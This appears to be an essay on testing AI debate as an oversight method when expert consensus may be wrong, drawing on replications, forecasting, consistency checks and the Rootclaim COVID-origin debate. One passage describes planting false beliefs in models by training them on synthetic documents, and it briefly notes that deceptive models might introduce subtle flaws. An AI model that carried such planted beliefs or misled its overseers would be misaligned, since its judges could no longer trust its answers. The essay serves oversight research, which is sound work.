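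Debate has an advantage here that ordinary research lacked, because the rules require one debater to argue that the conjecture is false. This gives the debater the first of the hints Gowers imagines using to guide an expert to a proof, which is to look for a counterexample. If both outcomes had seemed equally likely, this hint would have carried one bit of information. It carried more because few people thought the conjecture was false. Under the usual measure, −log₂ *p*, a hint pointing to an outcome with a probability of 5% carries about 4.3 bits.

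In a second version of the study, the correct debater would have the full proof in ordinary mathematical prose. The opponent would claim to have found a gap, and a judge with no training in algebraic number theory would have to decide who was right. This is closer to the situation debate is meant for. The experimenters would have the Lean proof but would not show it to the judge.

### What a proof leaves out

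A proof settles only the exact statement it proves. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* describes a Lean proof that, for every constant *C*, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with more than *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) unit-distance pairs. That refutes one version of Erdős's conjecture but leaves open the weaker version, in which the exponent only has to approach 1. For instance, *n*^(1 + 1/√(log log *n*)) eventually exceeds the first bound for any *C*, yet its exponent still approaches 1. This proof alone would not justify marking down a judge who defended the weaker version.

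According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean proof covers one counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, while the papers also state that infinitely many exist. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, reports that the papers reach the result by two routes, only one of which has a Lean proof. An answer key could include the existence of one counterexample now and add the stronger statement once Lean has checked it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant by the conjecture, but this is much less work than judging the proof.

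AI results also don't give a balanced sample of conjectures. Gowers could more easily imagine a model finding a counterexample than a proof, because it can try many possibilities and keep pursuing unlikely ones. A study would therefore need proved conjectures as controls. Cases may also overlap. *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026) could be another overturned expectation if somebody documents what specialists believed, but it would add less if both disproofs rely on the same idea from number theory.

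Mathematicians know that a conjecture isn't established, so a judge who sides against their guess departs less from expert opinion than one who sides against epidemiologists on whether a vaccine works. A mathematical debate also never requires the judge to decide whether a study had enough patients or a sensor was faulty. Good results would show that a judge can resist a popular expectation when the argument is purely logical, but most scientific disagreements are not purely logical.

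### Replications and clinical trials

A replication repeats a published experiment, usually with more participants and a plan fixed in advance. Before the results come in, researchers can ask specialists whether the original finding will hold up, or let them trade contracts that pay out if it does. The contract's price is roughly the traders' collective estimate of the probability that the finding will hold up.

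*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects covering 103 findings in the social and behavioural sciences. Prediction markets correctly predicted whether a finding would replicate 73% of the time. They were wrong about roughly 28 findings, far more than the six or so mislabeled claims that a 5% error rate would put in the COVID-19 debate study. With 28 cases, the margin of error on a departure rate near 50% would be about 19 percentage points. But a market price of 55% is hardly a consensus, and requiring a price above 80% would leave fewer cases.

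Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, collected cancer researchers' forecasts for the first replications in a large cancer biology project. On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance that a replication would again find a statistically significant effect. None of the five replications with reported results did. Researchers with more expertise in the specific topic were less accurate. Five studies is a very small sample, and some replications may have failed because the methods were hard to repeat, but a set of expert labels would hide this kind of shared optimism.

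In each debate, both sides would receive the original paper and the replication plan, and a scientist from another field would judge. One debater might argue that the effect fits a well-tested theory, and the other that the sample was small and the result barely significant. Half the judges could also see the market price before the debate. If their judgments ended up much closer to the price than those of the other judges, the study would have directly measured deference to experts.

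The key still contains errors. Suppose 60% of the original effects are real and each replication has a 90% chance of detecting a real one. Then 6% of all replications would miss a real effect, and about 1% would find a nonexistent effect by chance. The total error rate of about 7% is no better than the estimate for news claims checked against a single paper. But chance causes most of these errors, so experts and judges are unlikely to share them, and a researcher can correct the scores more safely.

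Plans for clinical trials often record expert optimism, because investigators decide how many patients they need based on how large an effect they hope to detect. *Delta inflation* (Aberegg, Richards and O'Brien, 2010) examined 38 trials of treatments meant to reduce deaths among critically ill patients. The investigators assumed an average reduction in mortality of about 10 percentage points, but the average reduction observed was 1.4. The assumed reductions overstate the investigators' confidence, since assuming a larger effect allows a smaller, cheaper trial. Asking specialists for a probability when recruitment begins would be more reliable. However, strong agreement will be rare, since a trial is ethical only where there is real doubt, and the answer may take years.

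### When models predict results better than specialists

BrainBench was an early sign that AI models could predict experimental results better than people in the field. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), its developers took abstracts from a neuroscience journal, wrote altered versions with different findings, and asked experts and models to pick the original. The 171 human experts were right 63% of the time, and the language models, which are now long out of date, averaged 81%.

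How difficult an item was for the models was only weakly related to how difficult it was for people, so the models did not simply repeat the specialists' mistakes. A debate study could therefore take the items on which most neuroscientists chose the altered version, have two models each argue for one version, and test whether a neuroscientist who reads the debate chooses the original.

Debate could be tested on questions that can be checked against published results and that models answer more accurately than neuroscientists, at 81% versus 63%. In the usual sandwiching design, experts know more than the AI and check its answers. Here the AI is ahead of the experts and the published results are used to check the answers, which is close to the situation in which supervisors need debate. If debate raised the neuroscientists' accuracy from 63% to 72%, it would have recovered half of the 18-point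 gap between them and the models. For comparison, neuroscientists could answer the same questions with help from a single AI consultant.

However, the models may not be able to explain what they know. The BrainBench team didn't ask them for reasons. It measured how well the model predicted the text of each version and counted the better-predicted one as the model's choice. A model could recognise a typical pattern of results without being able to defend its choice, in which case debate would recover little of the gap. The benchmark also counts the result one team published as the correct answer, and another laboratory might fail to replicate that result.

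Later results are mixed. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave people and models pairs of research ideas and asked which had done better in experiments. On questions about language processing, a version of GPT-4.1 they had trained for the task scored 64.4%, while human experts scored 48.9%, about the same as guessing. But leading general models also did no better than guessing, even with a tool for finding papers. Research from 2026 on scientific forecasting likewise found that leading models often predict results poorly. Experimenters should therefore check that the debaters outperform the experts on a set of questions before using it.

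### Forecasting questions

The outcomes of future events can't leak into a model's training data, and forecasters routinely record dated probabilities. Precisely worded questions about next year also have the same answers for everyone.

AI experts made a large error of this kind in 2022. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, they gave AI a median chance of 8.6% of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, gave it 2.3%. Two companies' systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. A debate file from 2022 could include the forecasts, the test scores of that year's models and their rate of improvement, but only a judge who did not know the outcome could use it.

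The same tournament suggests that argument may achieve little. Participants spent months discussing their forecasts and could earn money by writing persuasive reasons. The superforecasters ended with a 0.38% estimate of the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the AI specialists ended with 3%, with little sign that either group had persuaded the other. Nobody can score that question yet. The participants also judged their own arguments, whereas debate uses a judge with no position to defend.

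In the closest test with AI models, the models discussed questions rather than arguing opposing sides. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three models forecast 202 questions with known outcomes, read one another's forecasts and revise their own. When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked from the same information, the exchange reduced their log loss, a penalty for giving a low probability to what happened, by about 4%. Groups of three copies of one model didn't improve. Carro and colleagues' panels also benefited more from discussion when the judges were different models. Both results suggest that copies of one model have little to correct in each other.

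Nobody seems to have tested debate with assigned sides and a separate judge on forecasting questions. Such a study would be simple to run. Researchers would choose questions on which a crowd of forecasters is confident, assign one debater to the crowd's answer and the other to the opposite answer, and record the judge's probability before and after the debate. They would hold the debates before the event being forecast and publish the transcripts with dates.

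Chance makes the scoring harder, so the comparison should be between the judge's Brier score and the crowd's. If an event's real probability is π and someone says *p*, the expected score is

π(1 − π) + (*p* − π)².

The first term comes from chance and is the same for every forecaster. The second is the forecaster's own error. Suppose the crowd says 80% when the real chance is 60%, and a debate brings the judge to 65%. The crowd's expected score is 0.28 and the judge's is 0.2425. A study would need about 120 independent questions like this to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more in practice, because the crowd won't be overconfident on all of them. Questions that depend on the same event, such as several about one election, provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions.

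### Planting a false consensus

Psychologists have deliberately led groups to wrong answers since 1985, when Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden profile experiment. A group must choose the best of several candidates. Some facts are given to everyone, and others to only one person each. The shared facts favour a weaker candidate, but all the facts together favour a better one. Members therefore start out agreeing on the wrong answer, and the experimenter, who arranged the evidence, knows it is wrong.

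*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies and found that groups whose members each had only some of the facts were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had all the facts. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) tested 135 groups of three and found that groups whose members all began with the same wrong choice hardly ever corrected it. Groups whose members disagreed did better, even when nobody had started with the right choice. This is encouraging for debate, which creates disagreement by assigning sides. But experiments by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) suggest that assigned disagreement helps less, since people who sincerely disagreed stimulated better thinking than people assigned to play devil's advocate.

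A debate study could use a group of medical students as its expert panel. Suppose 20 students read three small trials in which an invented drug worked, and 18 conclude that it works. The full file also contains two larger trials that found no benefit. Both debaters see the full file, while the judge sees the panel's verdict and the debate. If the judge still concludes that the drug works, the researchers can check the transcript to see whether the dissenting debater failed to mention the larger trials or the judge ignored them. In control items, the extra trials confirm the panel's view.

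Researchers can do something similar with an AI model by writing many documents that treat a false statement as ordinary fact and continuing to train the model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained this way often used the false statement when reasoning about related questions and kept to it when challenged. Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were fragile. A plausible falsehood about a little-known enzyme would therefore make a better test than a false law of gravity.

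This method can separate the effect of the debaters' mistakes from the effect of the judge's. Language models in both roles learn from similar text, so they may share an expert mistake. The experimenter can train the false belief into the debaters alone, the judge alone, both or neither, and compare how often the judge reaches the truth. If a mistaken judge still reaches the truth when the debaters are well informed, improving the debaters would be the most urgent task. If the judge rejects even good arguments, better debaters won't be enough. Experimenters can also create an almost unlimited number of cases. About 385 planted errors would give a departure rate a margin of error of five percentage points, and no collection of historical errors is likely to be large enough to match that.

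### Finding the right reason

A judge can reject a false consensus for a bad reason, such as disliking the expert side's tone, or by guessing. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) built datasets that can be used to test for this. The datasets contain long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the invented language Lojban, with notes on where the flawed solutions go wrong. The team scored models on whether they recognised that a solution was flawed and whether they identified the same error as the experts.

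GPT-4o did about as well as Claude Opus 4 at spotting flawed solutions to a set of hard science questions, but worse at identifying the error. In the programming tasks, some arguments reached the correct verdict for faulty reasons. The best model correctly described the fault in those arguments only 40% of the time, and human experts did so 26% of the time. Recchia and colleagues note that the experts agreed so little on this task that some items may be ambiguous.

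The medical results show why expert notes are an unreliable answer key. Several clinicians established which solutions were wrong and why. A single clinician then reviewed the same material and identified the recorded error in 34% of the flawed solutions, compared with 80% for the best model. The panel was probably more reliable than one person, but errors that all its members missed would not appear in the notes, and a model that found one would get no credit. When an experimenter plants a false consensus, they know what is wrong without asking anyone. A study could therefore report how often judges rejected the false consensus and how often they also named the planted cause. If the figures were 60% and 30%, judges would have shown that they understood the problem in only half of their successful verdicts.

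Planted errors may be too easy a test, however. A missing trial is a single fact, and a judge can change their mind as soon as they hear about it. Doctors who believed that stress caused ulcers had been trained in that belief and prescribed according to it, and no single document would have changed their minds. Recchia and colleagues similarly warn that the flaws introduced into their data are partly artificial and that a deceptive model might make different ones.

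Experimenters can check whether planted errors are easier to catch than historical ones by showing both to judges without a debate. If the judges catch 40% of the planted errors and 10% of the historical ones, the planted set is too easy. The researchers could then keep only the planted errors that about one judge in ten catches unaided. They could also make the false belief harder to dislodge by planting several pieces of evidence that seem independent but share a hidden fault, such as results from three laboratories that all bought the same contaminated sample. The dissenting debater would then have to explain why all three results were wrong, which is closer to what Marshall and Warren had to do.

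## What can be tested when no answer is available?

Proofs, replications and planted errors all eventually give the experimenter an answer. Some questions people would want to ask a very capable AI system, such as how a particular pandemic began, may never get one. Researchers can still test debates on these questions, but the available tests are much better at showing that a verdict is wrong than that it is right.

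### Verdicts that contradict each other

If a judge rules a claim true after one debate and false after another, one of the verdicts is wrong, even if nobody knows which. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns this into a general method, using questions whose answers are unknown but must be related in a known way. For example, a forecaster who gives a football team a 50% chance of winning a tournament must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

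When no answer is available, a program's judgments can still be tested for consistency. Researchers tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning, yet in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In another position, Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to 0% after Black played the move Leela had recommended. Large contradictions were rare in random positions, but a program designed to search for them found up to nine times as many.

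Language models did worse. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, GPT-3.5 refused bail but approved it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. When GPT-4 forecast an event and its opposite, the two probabilities added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 10.9% of cases. Prompting it to consider both questions together reduced this to 2.9%, but its answers to reworded questions and its conditional probabilities became no more consistent. These models are long out of date, but the result is a reason not to assume that a system trained to pass one consistency test will pass others.

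A debate study could use the method by holding two debates on each claim, one on the claim itself and one on its negation. If the verdicts conflict, exactly one is wrong. So if 30% of the pairs conflict, at least 15% of all verdicts are wrong, whatever the truth about each claim. If the verdicts are consistent, either both are right or both are wrong, and the test can't distinguish these cases.

Passing a consistency check therefore doesn't show that a judge is accurate, as Fluri and colleagues acknowledge. A judge who repeats the consensus will usually pass, because the consensus seldom contradicts itself. Before 2009, for example, a judge would have passed by always accepting that cement injections relieved the pain of a fractured vertebra and always rejecting the opposite claim.

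A consistency test can catch an expert mistake only if the mistake conflicts with something else the judge accepts. For example, WHO stated that droplets carrying COVID-19 were too heavy to hang in the air, but in one experiment speech droplets stayed up for minutes. A judge who accepted both the statement and the experimental result would have to explain how they could both be true.

### Debaters who both expect to win

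*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) applied a consistency test to the debaters. Ten language models debated six policy proposals over three rounds and privately stated their chance of winning after each speech. In one version, each model debated an identical copy of itself. Only one side can win, so the two chances must add up to 100% and the average over all debaters must be 50%.

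The models put their chance of winning at an average of 64.1% after their opening speeches and 75.2% after their closing ones, which was an average overestimate of 25 percentage points by the end. In 35% of the debates, both copies put their chance above 75%. When told that their chance was exactly 50%, the models started at an average of 50.0% but still rose to 57.1%.

These figures don't depend on who won, which is useful because the researchers couldn't reliably tell. Their AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. The side opposing the proposal also won about 70% of the time, but a 70% chance for opponents leaves supporters with 30%, so the average is still 50%.

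A judge should therefore not take a debater's growing confidence as a sign that its case has improved. Asking the models to consider how their opponent could win limited the rise to about three points, but their final confidence still averaged 70%. These models date from early 2025, so newer ones may be better calibrated. Checking this would be cheap, since the original experiments cost $13 in total.

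The test does not measure whether any of the policies were good. A debater that answered "50%" every time would also pass without having followed the argument.

### Accuracy bounds from disagreeing experts

Disagreement between people also limits how accurate they can be. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) uses this limit to compare a model with human annotators when nobody has the correct labels.

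Suppose several annotators are each right with probability *a*. Two of them agree whenever both are right. If one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, this happens with probability at least *a*², so

*a* ≤ √(rate at which two annotators agree).

If pairs of annotators agree on 81% of items, each annotator is right at most 90% of the time. When annotators differ in ability, the method averages the agreement over all pairs to put an upper bound on their average accuracy.

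The method also needs a minimum for the model's accuracy, and it uses the rate at which the model agrees with the annotators' majority vote. This minimum is valid if, on the items the majority gets wrong, the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. A model that agrees with the majority on 93% of items is then right on at least 93% of them, and beats annotators whose accuracy is at most 90%.

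Xu and colleagues applied this method to a test in which five people had labelled each of 10,000 pairs of sentences according to whether one followed from the other. They estimated that the average annotator was right at most 87.9% of the time. A language model called SemBERT agreed with the majority on 91.9% of the pairs, so by this measure it was better than the average annotator. Beating the average annotator is easier than beating the majority vote, which can be much more accurate than any one person.

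For claims that are simply true or false, the condition on the model means that its departure rate, or how often it rejects the experts when they are wrong, must be above one half. Below that, the agreement score overstates the model's accuracy and can't serve as a minimum. The method therefore assumes that the departure rate is high enough, but a debate study needs to measure that rate for its judge.

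The method can go badly wrong if the experts share an error. Suppose that every expert is right on 90% of claims. On the other 10%, each expert independently has only a 20% chance of being right, so a large majority is wrong. The average expert is then right on 92% of claims. Pairs of experts agree on 96.8%, which gives an upper limit of 98.4% on the average expert's accuracy. A model that always repeats the majority has an agreement score of 100%, so by this method it counts as better than the experts. But it is right on only 90% of claims, compared with 92% for the average expert.

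Xu and colleagues tested their assumptions with pictures in which annotators had to identify the most common shape. When people got one wrong, the stronger of two image models was right 89.5% of the time. But that model had learned from computer-generated examples, so it was unlikely to repeat people's counting mistakes. A language model that has learned medicine from the medical literature is much more likely to repeat doctors' mistakes. The team recommends checking the assumptions against a few labels known to be correct, which isn't possible if the question has no known answer.

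The limit on the experts' own accuracy is more robust, because a shared error makes experts agree more often, which raises the limit but doesn't invalidate it. The limit could be a useful warning about an answer key written by individual specialists who often disagree. But when the experts are unanimous, the limit is 100%, so it doesn't rule out any level of accuracy.

### Measuring errors in the small steps

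A debate about an open question often depends on smaller questions that have answers, such as whether a cited trial had a control group. Researchers could measure how often judges get these wrong and infer from that how reliable the whole debate is.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* sets out when such an inference is valid. Its model is closer to consultancy than to debate, because a single AI system defends a claim and a person checks details. Suppose the AI claims that a conference schedule has no clashes. The person lists every requirement the schedule must meet, picks one at random, and compares the relevant entries with the original records. If the schedule breaks one of 100 requirements, each check has a 1% chance of finding the violation, however well the AI argues.

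Let *d* be the chance that a properly performed check exposes a false claim, and *h* the chance that the person performs the check properly. A false claim then survives *n* checks with probability at most

(1 − *hd*)*ⁿ*.

If *d* is 1% and *h* is 90%, it takes 332 passed checks to bring this below 5%. Such a long review can also reject true claims, because the person could make a mistake on any check and one failed check is enough for rejection. Even if the AI always answers properly, a true claim's guaranteed probability of passing under the model is only *hⁿ*, which is practically zero after 332 checks.

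A strong check can make a wrong answer unlikely to be accepted, even if the people applying it sometimes make mistakes. For example, a standard random test of matrix multiplication has at least a 50% chance of detecting a wrong result. Under assumed figures for human reliability, five such tests would accept a wrong result at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91% of the time.

The guarantee requires *d* and *h* to hold at every point in the conversation, whatever the AI has said so far, so an average measured across many people and questions isn't enough. Suppose judges wrongly pass 10% of false steps, and a false claim needs five false steps to get past them. If their mistakes are independent, false claims get through once in 100,000 times. But if judges pass every false step in one field out of ten and none in the others, false claims get through 10% of the time, even though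 the average error rate is the same. A mistake shared by a whole field would behave like the second case.

Error rates can also change with difficulty. In the paper's simulations, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 14.9% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged, and 66.9% of its right ones. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32.1% of the wrong answers and 25.0% of the right ones. These figures are for whole answers rather than single steps, but anyone who had measured Haiku's reliability only on GPQA Diamond would have greatly overestimated it on Humanity's Last Exam.

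In a debate, the opponent looks for the faulty step, so the judge doesn't need hundreds of random checks. If the opponent finds it 90% of the time and the judge then recognises it 80% of the time, together they catch 72% of false claims. Researchers could measure both rates by planting faults in arguments. But an opponent that shares the experts' mistake may never challenge the step containing it, and its success with planted faults wouldn't reveal this.

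A paper can also be wrong even when a judge correctly confirms that it reports what a debater says it does. No one has established how reliably people would perform these checks in practice. In 2020 experiments by William Saunders and colleagues, judges who each saw one step of an argument caught some invalid arguments, but their judgments varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### The Rootclaim debate on the origin of COVID-19

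One of the most thorough debates on an open scientific question was between people. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, runs Rootclaim, which uses Bayes' rule to estimate answers to disputed questions. Rootclaim had concluded that COVID-19 probably came from a laboratory, and Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions. Peter Miller, a programmer who had studied the origin of COVID-19 in his own time, accepted the bet on that question.

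Scott Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review* (2024) describes what followed. The two sides agreed on two judges, one with a background in bacteriology and immunology, the other an applied mathematician with experience in virology. Three sessions covered the early cases, the genetics of the virus and how to weigh the evidence. In each, both sides had an hour and a half to present their arguments, followed by three hours of questions. Both judges decided for Miller, who had argued that the virus came from animals.

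Nobody can yet score that verdict. According to The Conversation's *How conspiracy theories about COVID’s origins are hampering our ability to prevent* (2025), WHO's advisory group still considered the origin unproven in June 2025, though it called a natural origin the best-supported explanation.

Two matching verdicts are less impressive than they may seem, because both judges watched the same performance. Miller had estimated that a fair judge would side with him 80% of the time, so his chance of losing both verdicts would be only 4% if the judges' decisions were independent. Miller also performed exceptionally well. He seemed to remember every detail of every study and had slides ready for almost any objection. Wilf said in his closing argument that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone else in the world.

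With one debater on each side, no one can tell how much of the result came from the evidence and how much from Miller's skill. In AI debate, two copies of a model can argue a question many times and swap sides. This would remove the difference in general ability, but each copy might still argue better for the answer it had learned to believe.

The debate did help people see that much of the disagreement concerned the Wuhan market where doctors found many of the first known cases. Miller put the chance that an outbreak from a laboratory would first appear there at 1 in 10,000, because about one Wuhan resident in 10,000 worked at the market. Wilf replied that a crowded indoor market was a likely place for an outbreak to grow, and that such extreme odds left no room for a mistake in Miller's reasoning. Some smaller points were easier to check. When Wilf cited 92 suspected cases from before the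 market outbreak, Miller answered that investigators had later tested samples from those patients and found no COVID-19.

Alexander compared estimates by the two debaters, the two judges and two observers, including himself. Their odds spanned 23 orders of magnitude. Most of that range came from Miller, whose most extreme figures were a joke, as Alexander explains in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*. The four people who hadn't taken a side all favoured a natural origin, but their odds still differed by a factor of 50, which is the difference between a probability of 50% and one of 98%.

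Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, blames the verdict partly on such numbers. He says his own figures were moderate and Miller's were extreme, so when the judges couldn't decide between the sides and ended up with something like an average, the result favoured Miller. But the judges described their calculations as secondary to their general reasoning.

Alexander moved from about 50% to 90% in favour of a natural origin. Wilf didn't change his mind, and Rootclaim soon published an even higher probability for a laboratory origin. These reactions measure how persuasive the debate was. We also can't learn much from which side won, because a group of superforecasters put the chance of a natural origin at 75% at around the same time, and a survey of 168 experts also leaned that way. A judge could have chosen Miller by following either the evidence or the experts.

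Later opinion doesn't solve the problem. In *Open Thread 446* (2026), Alexander says he won $250,000 by betting that superforecasters would not come to favour a laboratory origin for the virus within two years. Their views had hardly changed. He says he was betting at least as much on people rarely changing their minds as on where the virus came from. The forecasters' opinion decided the bet, just as expert consensus decides the score when it is used as the answer key, and it could be wrong for the same reasons.

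### AI judges on questions without a consensus

A good judge should be able to say when neither side has clearly won. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on questions that divide people, including moral dilemmas, political controversies and unsolved scientific problems such as whether parallel universes exist. Each model answered the questions directly, where it could give a neutral answer, and also judged debates between two copies of itself, where it could declare a tie.

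On the unsolved problems, the models were much less likely to stay neutral when judging debates than when answering directly. The rate of neutral answers fell by between 28 percentage points, for a small Llama model from Meta, and 85 points, for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These are old models, and choosing a winner isn't always a mistake, since one side may have argued better. But if a developer used the verdicts for training, it would reward the winning debater for its position on a question such as parallel universes, even though the judge had no way of knowing whether that position was right.

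How often a judge declared a tie depended mostly on the judge. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared ties in 8% to 11% of debates and the small Llama model in 62% to 65%, whichever of the five models were debating. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that judges tend to keep their initial stance regardless of the debaters. The tie rates alone don't establish this, because a judge could declare the same number of ties while choosing different winners, but the conclusion fits Carro and colleagues' 2025 finding that a Claude 3.5 Haiku judge usually favoured the same side of a question, whichever model defended it.

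Researchers could test directly, without an answer key, whether a judge relies more on the arguments or on its own opinion. They could have a strong model argue one side of a question and a weak model argue the other, then have the models switch sides. If the judge chose the same answer both times, its own opinion probably mattered more than the arguments. Researchers could also invent two drugs and write a file with equally good evidence for each. After a debate about which drug works better, they would swap the names throughout the transcript and show it to a fresh copy of the judge. If the judge gave the first drug a 70% chance of being better before the swap, it should give the second drug 70% afterwards. Any difference would have to come from the names.
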